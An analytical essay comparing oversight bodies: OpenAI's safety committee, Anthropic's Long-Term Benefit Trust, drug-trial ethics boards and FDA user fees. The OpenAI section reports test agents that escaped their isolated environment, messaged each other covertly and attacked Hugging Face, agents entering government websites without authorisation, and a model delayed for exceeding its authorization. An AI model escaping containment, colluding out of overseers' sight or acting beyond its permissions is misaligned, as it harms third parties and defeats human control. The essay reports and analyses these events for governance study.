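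In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. The *OpenAI Report Card* suggests that his appointment was a public relations move. That may have been the motive, but a company that wanted a docile committee is unlikely to have picked someone with these views.

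The nonprofit could also lose a lot of money by being cautious. It owns 26 percent of the company, a stake worth close to $200 billion, so a delay that cut the company's value by 1 percent would cost the nonprofit about $2 billion. The directors must ignore such losses when they make decisions about safety. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for people who sit on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

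### What the committee has done

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal group assesses a model and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, unless the committee steps in. The framework predates the restructuring. The agreement with California promises the committee an "effective approval right", which suggests that a release needs its consent. OpenAI has not published the contract that would show which description is right, as Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics who track the agreement, complains.

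The committee has nevertheless used its power. In May 2026 Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". The committee had also delayed other releases by asking for more data before its final review. He said the committee had met no pushback. His testimony is the best evidence that any of these overseers has held back a commercial product.

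Kolter did not testify about which models the committee delayed, for how long or at what cost. A delay is much cheaper than a ban. Suppose a new model would earn $5 million a day more than the one it replaces (an invented figure). Ten extra days of testing would cost at most $50 million, and less if customers waited, while dropping the model would cost about $1.8 billion in a year. The lack of pushback might mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee has only asked for things that managers were willing to give.

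A more serious problem involved models OpenAI had not yet released. In July 2026 the company disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, which draws on OpenAI's technical report and press coverage, agents that should have had no contact with each other had been exchanging messages since May. On June 27 OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7. Around 700 agents then took part in the attack, and OpenAI took a week to realise they were its own.

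The committee's remit covers the company's safety practices in "model development and deployment", so it extends to harm that a model causes before release, which a power to halt releases would not prevent. The committee could in principle have stopped the tests if someone had told it about the warning signs. Not For Private Gain could not find out whether anyone did. It also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time directors, has any staff of its own.

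OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack. Meanwhile, the company restarted its largest training run on August 28, less than six weeks after disclosing the breach. An approval right over safety ought to cover that kind of decision, but outsiders don't know whether the committee approved the restart.

### The model OpenAI held back in September 2026

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it was delaying a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*), meaning that it was too ready to do things nobody had allowed. OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models the week before.

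The public evidence suggests that management, rather than the committee, decided to delay the model. If the committee had ordered the delay, this would be the most impressive case here, because the company appears to have given up money for safety. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the delay, and the article doesn't mention the committee. Under the framework, the formal decision would have been Altman's or his designate's. The committee may have asked awkward questions first, as Kolter said it had done with other models, but the delay can't be credited to it without evidence.

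OpenAI also had commercial and political reasons to wait. It had recently disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and Altman was publicly calling for the industry to slow down. Technology executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, shortly before the White House announced an accord on AI safety. Another incident would have been unusually damaging that week, so the sceptics' inequality could have favoured delay even without a committee.

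Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. But he wanted a way to find out how OpenAI had reached it, and did not think such choices should depend only on a voluntary company process. OpenAI's agreement with California makes the process less voluntary than he implied, but no more transparent.

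### Three dismissed researchers write to the committee

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over what it called a "breach of trust", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

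The researchers took their case to the Safety and Security Committee and two other internal bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say they followed the company's norms at the time. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator, in the Hugging Face investigation, while OpenAI was still writing the rules for it. Balesni says senior people supported his talks with other companies about keeping AI systems monitorable. Wang says that OpenAI's IT staff failed to remove her access to an executive's email after she asked them to, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

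Outsiders can't tell who is right because OpenAI's evidence is not public. Part-time directors learn about problems mostly from employees and outside evaluators, and Korbak had worked with both on the investigation the committee was overseeing. Whoever is right, the committee may hear less in future if the dismissals frightened other employees, as the letter argues. The agreement with California gives the committee no say over whom the company dismisses.

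The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring independent evaluators into the company, to make sure its most advanced models can still be monitored, and to let safety staff speak openly with outside experts. On November 16 OpenAI announced that METR and three other organisations would begin such evaluations, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. That meets part of the first request, but Altman had made the promise publicly on September 12, before the dismissals, so the announcement is poor evidence that the letter or the committee changed the company's mind.

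### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The company's prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), describes a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" with five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other investors | General matters, one vote a share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
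| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1 percent of all votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trust chooses four of the seven directors, and the founders' single share decides who fills the other three seats. Even if every other shareholder voted together, the founders would win by 50.1 percent to 49.9. The arrangement therefore protects Anthropic's mission very well against outside investors who might want faster profits, but much less well against the founders.

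Anthropic designed the trust for five members with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust's share brings it no income, so any money for staff or advice must come from elsewhere. The founders helped select the first trustees. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on so few people was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

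The trust's power over a product is slow and indirect. Frazier had seen no explicit rule that decisions about releasing a dangerous model must go to the board. If the trustees wanted to stop a model due out next week, they would have to persuade the directors they had chosen to raise the matter and outvote the rest. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them, but by then the model might already be on sale.

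### Who can overrule the trust

A supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders has always been able to amend the Long-Term Benefit Trust and its powers, according to the lawyers who drafted it. They explained its design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. A sceptical essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, quotes them as describing the stockholders' power as "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. Anthropic confirmed that stockholders would not need the trustees' consent. The essay raises the suspicion that the threshold might be low enough to make the trust useless, but this could not be checked without the unpublished agreement.

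Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This would not be easy, because changing the structure needs agreement from several parties, according to Stokel-Walker. Lichtenberg reports that the founders' share loses its special power once their holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's power has no end date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

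For now, employees may hold the deciding votes in a serious conflict between the founders and the trust. OpenAI's employees had no such legal role in 2023 but still brought Altman back. At Anthropic, a similar revolt could apparently end in a lawful vote. Employees might not side with the founders, since many join because they worry about AI, but those who own shares also lose money when a product does not ship.

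The company's spending plans would influence such a vote. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it had on hand. Blocking a flagship model would cut off income the company needs to meet those commitments. Mowshowitz also interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless its competitors do. On that reading, trustees who wanted it to stop alone would be asking it to go back on what it had told investors.

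### Reading the trust's silence

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has used its power to choose directors, but there is no public record of it blocking or delaying a product. When Anthropic dropped most of its safety pledge in February 2026, outsiders couldn't tell whether the trustees opposed the change in private, supported it or played no part.

The trustees might be silent because they agree with the company, because they are saving their power for a more serious dispute, or because they know they would lose. Silence alone is almost no help in telling these explanations apart. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an observer initially considers the three equally likely, and puts the chance of three years without a public clash at 90 percent if the trustees agree, 80 percent if they are holding back, and 95 percent if they expect to lose. After three quiet years, the observer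 should put the explanations at 34, 30 and 36 percent, barely changed from 33 percent each.

The OpenAI committee's requests for delays became public when its chair testified in a lawsuit. Nobody has questioned Anthropic's trustees under oath, so they may have talked managers out of a release without anyone outside the company hearing of it.

Agreement between the trustees and the founders still seems the most likely explanation, mainly because of how the trust began. The founders wrote the mission, helped pick the first trustees and gave them the job of protecting it, and those trustees then chose their successors. Trustees chosen this way will probably share the founders' view of which risks are worth taking. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, which would also make clashes over particular models rare. Weakness may also be part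 of the explanation, but it would become visible only if the trustees and the founders disagreed about something expensive.

After the stock market listing, the public would soon learn if the trustees dismissed one of the four directors they had chosen, because a listed US company generally has to report a director's removal within four business days. The public would still not learn if the trustees got what they wanted by giving a warning instead.

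## Ethics review of medical research paid for by drug companies

A drug trial in the United States cannot legally start without approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a veto that most technology companies' ethics committees lack. But the drug company often chooses the IRB and pays for the review, so an IRB that refuses too often may lose customers.

### From submission to approval

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, describes the review process in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). A researcher sends the IRB the study's detailed plan, called a protocol, and the consent form participants will sign. If the study involves an experimental drug or more than minimal risk, a majority of the members, including at least one who is not a scientist, must meet to discuss it. For many low-risk studies, one experienced member can do the review alone.

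The IRB's members ask whether the researchers have kept risks as low as possible and whether the likely benefits justify the risks that remain. They also check that the researchers will choose participants fairly and that the consent form tells people enough to decide whether to take part. They can approve the study, refuse it or require changes. Once a trial starts, the researchers need the IRB's agreement to alter the protocol and must report unexpected problems. The IRB reviews a drug trial again at least once a year.

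### Which studies need approval

In 1972, the press revealed that government researchers in the Tuskegee syphilis study had withheld penicillin from Black men for decades. Two years later, Congress first required IRBs, for research funded by federal health grants. Two sets of federal rules now require IRB review. The Common Rule covers research that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) or any of 19 other federal bodies conducts or supports. FDA rules cover research on drugs, medical devices and other products the agency regulates, whoever pays for it. A privately funded study outside both categories needs no IRB under federal law, even if it tests a new kind of surgery.

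Most experiments by technology companies fall into this gap. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people, and the results came out two years later (The Cornell Daily Sun, 2014). Some people saw fewer positive posts than usual, and others saw fewer negative ones. *Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet* quotes the researchers' paper, which reported that people who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive and more negative posts themselves, while the other group did the opposite.

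Facebook had not asked these people to take part, but argued that they had agreed to experiments by accepting its terms of use. Relias Media's *Special Report* explains that federal rules did not apply to the company because it received no federal research money and was not seeking approval for a drug or device. Two of the researchers came from Cornell University, which must follow the rules. According to a university statement in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review*, Cornell's IRB decided it did not need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment independently and the Cornell professor involved had access only to the results. The journal later published a notice of concern about consent, which Retraction Watch reproduced, but did not retract the paper.

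An IRB might have made Facebook ask users for permission, or at least tell them afterwards, but it could not have judged the news feed itself. If Facebook had made the same change for every user as an ordinary update, there would have been no study to review. For similar reasons, writers who test several headlines on a website's readers need no committee's approval, as *The Upworthy Research Archive* notes.

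Companies that want to publish their research have a reason to seek ethics review, because journals typically ask for it, according to *Exploring Ethics*. Facebook's critics learned of its experiment only because the company published the results. The bioethicist Eric Meslin told Relias Media that singling out Facebook "could drive research underground and make it more secretive".

### IRBs for hire

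Most IRBs belong to universities and hospitals. GAO calls an IRB "independent" if it belongs to no organisation that conducts or sponsors research. Some independent IRBs are nonprofit, but the largest are commercial. Independent IRBs made up only 2 percent of US IRBs in 2021, but they reviewed 48 percent of research on experimental drugs, up from 25 percent in 2012. They had overtaken university IRBs, which reviewed 42 percent. The pandemic may have exaggerated the last part of this rise, because it shut down much university research.

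Independent IRBs grew partly because drug companies were paying for more trials, many of them outside universities. Regulators also encouraged multi-site trials to use a single IRB, and since 2020 the Common Rule has required this for most federally supported research. An IRB with full-time staff can handle such a trial more easily than a committee of professors can.

Speed is another attraction of independent IRBs. Two of them told GAO that they took about 3 weeks from submission to final approval, while two IRBs at research institutions took about 18. If a drug will earn $1 million a day once it is on sale (an invented figure), and only ethics review is holding up the trial, saving 15 weeks is worth $105 million, far more than a review costs. Slower IRBs may take longer because they meet less frequently and their members are often unpaid volunteers with other jobs, rather than because they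 are more careful.

These profits attracted private equity firms, which buy companies to sell them later for more. Two groups backed by such firms, WCG and Advarra, formed through mergers and then bought other IRBs. In 2021 they handled about 92 percent of the drug research that independent IRBs reviewed, or roughly 44 percent of all the drug research in GAO's analysis.

This ownership can create conflicts that a university IRB would not have. An investor in the IRB may also own part of a company whose studies it reviews, and the IRB's parent may sell advice on trial design to the same customers. Federal rules bar individual members from reviewing studies in which they have a conflict, but do not require an IRB to manage its parent's conflicts. Some commercial IRBs do so anyway, for example by barring members from owning shares in the company and keeping sales staff out of meetings. Most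 of the 11 experts GAO consulted still worried that pressure for profit or speed might distract from harm to participants. One also thought private equity had paid for better-trained staff.

### The dispute over for-profit review

In *Should Society Allow Research Ethics Boards to Be Run As For-Profit Enterprises?* (*PLoS Medicine*, 2006), Emanuel, Lemmens and Elliot argued both sides. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel defended for-profit IRBs. He called profit status a tax designation that indicates little about the quality of a review. He argued that university IRBs have conflicts too, because members judge their own colleagues' work and the university wants the money and prestige that trials bring. He also pointed out that the FDA had sent only one warning letter to a for-profit IRB, but hundreds to IRBs at nonprofit institutions.

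Trudo Lemmens and Carl Elliott replied that the sponsor pays a commercial IRB's entire fee and can switch to another IRB. They described a Miami research company that recruited undocumented immigrants for trials in a converted motel. The wife of a company vice president owned an IRB that approved some of its studies. Emanuel dismissed their cases as three anecdotes with no bearing on the major commercial IRBs. Lemmens and Elliott answered that conflict-of-interest rules exist because outsiders can rarely tell whether money has influenced a particular decision.

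Emanuel's count of warning letters is weak evidence because there were far more nonprofit IRBs to receive them. GAO later calculated that 7 percent of FDA inspections of independent IRBs between 2010 and 2021 found problems serious enough for official action, compared with 4 percent of all IRB inspections. The most common faults in the FDA's letters were poor meeting minutes and missing written procedures, so the higher rate doesn't show that independent IRBs are worse at protecting people.

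Emanuel also said that federal officials had called on Western, the largest commercial IRB, to re-review studies at universities whose research they had suspended. Shamoo and Woeckner (2006) reported in *Research Ethics Boards*, a letter to the journal, that the head of the federal office denied this.

Three members of a Canadian for-profit board defended it in another letter. According to Lestou, Ondrusek and Blajchman (2006), in *Research Ethics Boards*, its owners had no vote, and its reviewers were outside consultants who were paid the same whether or not they approved a study. These rules keep a reviewer from profiting directly from an approval, but the company still needs customers and decides which reviewers to hire. Lemmens and Elliott (2006) noted in their reply, in *Research Ethics Boards*, that the same board had approved a trial of an immune-suppressing drug in which several participants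 caught tuberculosis. Critics, including Lemmens, faulted the board for not requiring basic tuberculosis screening.

### Industry ties at universities

Emanuel was right that university IRBs have conflicts of interest too. The sociologist Eric Campbell and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 893 IRB members at 100 academic institutions for *Financial relationships between institutional review board members and industry* (2006), and about two-thirds responded. Of those, 36 percent had had at least one financial relationship with industry in the previous year, such as consulting or paid speaking. About 15 percent said their IRB had reviewed a study sponsored by a company they had ties to, or by one of its competitors.

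Campbell and colleagues repeated the survey in 2014 at the most research-intensive US medical schools and teaching hospitals. They compared 493 answers with 439 from the earlier round, according to *Study suggests progress in reporting, management of IRB conflicts of interest* (2015).

| Share of IRB members, percent | 2005 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Had any relationship with industry | 37.2 | 32.1 |
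| Served on a company's speakers bureau | 13.8 | 4.2 |
| Felt institutional pressure to approve a study that was not ready | 18.6 | 10.0 |
| Always disclosed a conflict (members with conflicts) | 54.9 | 80.0 |
| Voted despite a conflict (members with conflicts) | 35.2 | 24.9 |

Disclosure clearly improved, but the declines in industry ties and in voting despite a conflict were small enough to be due to chance. Members also reported their own behaviour, and those who had broken the rules may have been less willing to answer or to admit it.

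University IRBs can face commercial pressure too. In interviews for *Members of the Same Club*, the director of one IRB said that companies send more research to institutions that review it quickly, so "from a business perspective, faster turn-around pays off".

No study has directly compared how well the two kinds of IRB protect people, but GAO interviewed 11 IRBs about their practices. Four of the five at research institutions routinely visited researchers to see how they were running their studies, but only two of the six independent ones did. However, none of the four made routine visits when reviewing research for other institutions, so the difference may have more to do with distance than with profit.

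### An invented study

Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, described to Congress an undercover operation in which GAO investigators tested three independent IRBs. The investigators made up a company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched FDA examples of significant-risk products. The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO* reports that they called it Adhesiabloc and modelled it on a real product that the FDA had withdrawn from the market.

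Coast IRB, a commercial review board, approved the study unanimously. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". Coast had asked the company to simplify the consent form, but had not asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the protocol. It also accepted a false claim that the FDA had already cleared the device, although a search of the agency's public database would have cast doubt on the claim.

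The other two IRBs did much better, though neither questioned the forged licence. One asked for the animal results, and an employee later called the protocol "junk". A member of the second board called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

Coast later said it had discovered the fraud itself on March 6, 2009, according to CenterWatch's *IRB Uncovers Congressional 'Sting' Operation*, but it had already approved the study by then. After an FDA warning letter listed five serious violations, Coast announced it would close, according to CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation*.

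The test can't show how common such failures are, because it covered only three IRBs and the investigators picked ones that asked for less paperwork at the start. But Coast had approved trials for major drug companies, so it was not a fringe operation.

The investigators also set up a fake IRB, which used a mailbox as its office and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a study involving invasive surgery, and five other companies enquired. The surgery study was privately funded and involved no FDA-regulated product, so the fake IRB could have approved it without registering with any federal agency. Kutz says the investigators turned the company away and destroyed its documents.

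### Choosing a lenient IRB

Two of the three IRBs objected to GAO's study, but a real company could have gone ahead with Coast's approval alone. The easiest way around an IRB's veto is often to apply to another IRB, a practice critics call "IRB shopping".

As a made-up example, suppose each IRB independently has a 90 percent chance of rejecting a dangerous study. The study has a 10 percent chance of approval if the sponsor must accept the first decision, but a 41 percent chance if the sponsor can try up to five IRBs. Most sponsors would probably rather fix the study, because an injured participant can ruin a drug's prospects. But the possibility of losing a customer can also make an IRB more lenient, even if it has never rejected a study.

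Nobody knows how often sponsors shop for an IRB. The FDA once asked for comments on the practice. According to Lemmens and Elliott, most replies came from the industry, and the agency accepted the claim that shopping was not a serious concern.

The move to a single IRB for each trial makes the choice of IRB more important. A trial at 20 hospitals once needed approval from up to 20 IRBs, and each could keep the trial out of its own hospital. Now one IRB's approval may cover all 20 hospitals.

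A government can prevent IRB shopping by giving each IRB exclusive authority over an area, as France, Denmark and parts of Switzerland had done by the early 1990s. Basel adopted the rule after a scandal in 1999, when investigators found that a research company was giving participants consent forms in languages they didn't understand. The doctor in charge had no licence to practise medicine and was local director of the commercial IRB that approved the research. Basel approved no commercial IRBs under its new system, and Switzerland's highest court upheld the rules.

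The United Kingdom limits companies' choice of ethics committee by running the committees publicly. The Health Research Authority, a government body, oversees the National Health Service's research ethics committees in England and works with its counterparts in the rest of the UK. Companies apply through a central system, and one committee's opinion covers the whole UK. The members are volunteers, and the committees charge nothing for a review, so they don't lose income if they turn a company away. A company that is refused can't hire a private committee to approve the trial instead, but it can revise the study and apply again, or appeal to another committee, which sees the reasons for the refusal.

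Even Emanuel favoured something similar, a network of regional organisations that would remove conflicts between reviewers and researchers. A less drastic reform would let companies keep paying for review but not choose the reviewer. Companies already pay user fees to the FDA and cannot take their applications to a rival agency. Researchers have also tested assigning auditors at random.

Public committees can fail too. In March 2006, six healthy men in London suffered organ failure after taking an experimental drug called TGN1412. A research ethics committee and the UK's drug regulator had both approved the trial. A government that wants to attract trials also has a reason to want quick approvals, even if its committees earn nothing from approving them.

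### Whether review prevents harm

Federal inspectors mainly check whether an IRB follows the rules. GAO found that the FDA averaged 133 inspections a year from 2010 to 2021, covering about 13 percent of the organisations that run IRBs under its authority. HHS's Office for Human Research Protections averaged seven a year, covering less than 1 percent of those it oversees, and had three or four staff for this work. It did not complete a routine inspection of an independent IRB until 2022. The agencies target IRBs that review many studies, but some of their data are wrong. For example, one organisation with eight IRBs reported its combined total for each of them, which overstated its workload eightfold.

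Neither agency has measured whether IRBs protect people, though official reports had urged federal agencies to work on this since 1998. IRBs mostly track how many studies they review, how quickly they do it and how satisfied their customers are.

Individual failures are easier to find. In 2002, a 47-year-old man died in a Texas trial of an antipsychotic drug after 22 days of fever and other symptoms. The drug's warning label listed some of the serious side effects he suffered, but the IRB had not made sure participants knew about them, according to Kutz.

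Harm can also be hard to define. In a trial at 22 US sites, premature babies received either higher or lower levels of oxygen, both within medical guidelines. Babies in the lower-oxygen group were less likely to develop an eye disease that can cause blindness, but more likely to die. Federal officials later faulted a university IRB for approving consent forms that left out these risks. The trial also led paediatricians to recommend higher oxygen levels, which may have saved other babies.

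Counting injuries would not be enough to compare IRBs, because researchers, sponsors and regulators also affect safety. Serious injuries may also be too rare to show which IRBs review well. Suppose, for illustration, that good review cuts avoidable serious injuries from 4 to 2 in every 10,000 participants. If a careful IRB and a careless one each oversaw 20,000 participants, the expected numbers of injuries would be four and eight, and chance alone could produce a gap that size. The count also leaves out the harm that an IRB prevents by refusing or changing a study.

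Experts have suggested indirect measures, such as surveying participants, having outsiders observe meetings, or sending IRBs mock studies with planted ethical problems. GAO's undercover test was a crude version of the mock-study method. Repeating it with a random sample of commercial and university IRBs would show which kind catches dangerous studies more often, though not how many injuries that prevents.

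## Whether company fees change what drug regulators approve

A drug company that dislikes one commercial IRB can hire another, but it cannot sell a drug in the United States without the FDA's approval. The company also pays the FDA for the review and helps negotiate what the agency promises in return. Critics argue that this arrangement has made the FDA too quick to approve drugs and too willing to accept weak evidence.

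### A fee in exchange for a deadline

In the 1980s the FDA often took more than two years to review a new drug. People dying of AIDS campaigned for faster decisions, and drug companies wanted to start selling sooner. The agency needed more reviewers. In *Drug Money*, an investigation by the watchdog group POGO, David Kessler, then the FDA's commissioner, says that funding from Congress was "our first, second, and third choice" but not realistic.

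Congress instead passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA). Companies pay fees, the FDA uses the money to hire reviewers, and the agency aims to finish its reviews by set dates. An application cost $100,000 in 1993, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review article for emergency physicians. By the 2025 fiscal year, the fee was $4.3 million for an application with clinical data and just over $400,000 a year for an approved product, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

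A company pays the FDA the same fee whether the agency approves or refuses its drug, and gets no refund if the decision is late. The FDA aims to decide 90 percent of applications within 10 months for a standard drug and 6 months for one that gets priority. For drugs with a new active ingredient, that period now starts 60 days after the company applies.

The pressure arises because PDUFA lapses every five years unless Congress renews it. The National Academies' *Resources for the Drug Safety System*, a chapter of an influential 2006 report on the FDA, explains that if the agency kept missing its targets, the industry would push for changes at the next renewal. Some staff told the report's committee that they felt this pressure, knowing that jobs would be lost if the industry turned against the fees. Others noticed no effect on their work, and managers said any responsible agency would set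 such targets.

Before each renewal, FDA officials and industry representatives meet in private to negotiate the agency's targets and how it will spend the fees. They produce a "commitment letter", which the FDA sends to Congress along with its proposals for the new law. The FDA must also consult patient and consumer groups, but it meets them much less often. POGO counted 70 meetings with industry in 2015 and early 2016, and six with other groups. The FDA's *PDUFA VIII*, a web page on the current round, lists 57 industry meetings and three with other groups between November 2025 and early January 2026. Many of the industry meetings covered narrow technical matters, so these counts exaggerate the difference in influence.

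The other groups are often not very independent either. *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* (Ziaks, Koda and colleagues, 2026) found that 45 of 54 participants in the previous round's public meetings had ties to the drug industry.

A regulator can charge companies fees without negotiating its performance targets with them. Companies that sell shares pay the Securities and Exchange Commission a registration fee, which the agency adjusts to meet budget targets that Congress sets. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter told the Project On Government Oversight that no other agency lets industry shape its agenda as much as the FDA does.

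### How much of the budget companies provide

User fees supply nearly half of the FDA's total budget, which covers drugs as well as work such as food safety, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Worst of Both Worlds*. Ziaks and colleagues report that fees supplied more than 70 percent of the agency's budget for human drugs in the 2025 fiscal year.

European and British regulators rely even more on company fees. *From FDA to MHRA* (Demasi, 2022), published in the medical journal *BMJ*, compared six regulators, including the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Its figures are mostly for 2020 and 2021, when fees still made up 65 percent of the FDA's budget for human drugs.

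| Regulator | Budget from industry, percent | Decisions that approved a new medicine, percent | New drugs approved by a faster route, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 96 | 94 | 20 |
| European Union (EMA) | 89 | 88 | 50 |
| United Kingdom (MHRA) | 86 | 98.5 | 36 |
| Japan | 85 | Not disclosed | 26 |
| United States (FDA, human drugs) | 65 | 69 | 68 |
| Canada | 50.5 | 83 | 16 |

The three regulators that depended most on industry money approved a larger share of applications than the American and Canadian regulators did. Critics of fees would expect this, but five regulators are too few to rule out other explanations. Companies in Europe, for instance, often withdraw an application when they expect a refusal, which can keep failures out of the count. The regulators that depended most on industry money were not the ones that used faster approval routes most. The FDA was, though it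 got a smaller share of its budget from industry than any of the others except Canada's regulator.

### The renewal due in 2027

The current fee law expires on September 30, 2027. The FDA (2026) told patient and consumer groups on May 20 that its negotiations with industry had ended, and it published a draft commitment letter in August. It must send the final version to Congress by January 15, 2027, according to Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*. Congress will then have about eight months to pass a law covering 2028 to 2032.

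Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VII's Big Commitments* reports that fee deals had grown with each renewal and that the letter for the current one ran to 71 pages. Hobbs (2026) notes in *Watchdog Wednesday* that the new deal is shorter and cheaper than its predecessor, a first in thirty years. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes one change that would let the FDA take three more months to settle factory problems that inspectors find late in a review, instead of refusing the drug.

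The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wants the fees renewed quickly. Its *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) credits them with raising the share of new medicines approved first in the United States from 30 percent in 1992 to about 70 percent. Consumer groups told the FDA in April that they were worried about public health, transparency and independent researchers' access to data (FDA, 2026).

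Support for fees doesn't follow party lines. Citeline's *Debate On FDA User Fee Reauthorization Begins To Take Shape* reports that Democratic congressman Jake Auchincloss defended them, while FDA deputy commissioner Grace Graham repeated criticisms made by the Republican administration's health secretary. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, but RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup* reports that an FDA official still expects the fees to be renewed.

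### What the fee laws changed besides fees

The FDA would have to dismiss reviewers if the fees lapsed, so Congress is under great pressure to renew them, and legislators use the renewal bill to pass other changes to drug policy. In *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, Mitchell, Trivedi and Bach (2022) examined three decades of these changes. According to Demasi, they concluded that reliance on fees has contributed to lower standards of evidence and ultimately harmed patients.

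Some of the changes relaxed what companies have to prove. The 1997 renewal allowed the FDA to accept one good trial with confirmatory evidence, where it had usually wanted two. The 2012 renewal created new ways for a drug to qualify for faster review without evidence that it offers any benefit over existing treatments, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*.

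But the 2007 renewal gave the FDA power to order safety studies of drugs already on sale and to require new warnings on labels, neither of which companies had much reason to want. The 2022 renewal had almost no additions. Republicans insisted on a bill without major ones, and Democrats gave in four days before the fees expired, as Al-Faruque (2022) reported in *Lawmakers attach user fees to CR, plan to revisit riders after mid-terms*.

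A history of the fee laws can show which policies passed along with the fees, but not whether Congress would have passed them separately. Congress might have done so with the policy on "real-world evidence", such as medical records. In 2016 the FDA agreed in its fee negotiations to make more use of this evidence when judging drugs, and that December Congress promoted the same idea in the 21st Century Cures Act, which was not a fee law.

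The fees most clearly affected safety work after approval. The first two fee laws did not let the FDA spend the money on monitoring drugs already on sale, and the third allowed it only within narrow limits. According to the National Academies, the number of fee-funded staff reviewing new drugs rose from 600 to 1,320 between 1996 and 2004, while the office that monitored drugs after approval grew from 52 people to 90. In 2004 Merck withdrew its arthritis drug Vioxx, which raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. More safety staff might not have caught the danger sooner, but the fee laws had made it hard for the FDA to hire them. Congress has since let the agency spend much more of the fee money on safety.

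### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, tested whether deadlines lead to worse decisions. They found that FDA approvals bunched up in the last two months before a deadline, which had not happened before the fee law. They first estimated that the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in those two months as for drugs approved at other times. The FDA withdraws few drugs, so this estimate was very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

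FDA staff challenged the data in the same journal a few months later, and Carpenter and colleagues issued corrected figures, so the original estimate is not reliable as published. A 2012 follow-up by Carpenter and three other researchers, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, again linked approvals just before a deadline with more withdrawals, serious warnings and safety alerts.

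A separate team, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), reached a similar result with later drugs. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, they followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Safety problems emerged 1.9 times as often in those approved near a deadline. However, drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many problems as the others. Quick reviews were therefore not dangerous in themselves, perhaps because the FDA finishes soonest with the drugs that raise the fewest doubts.

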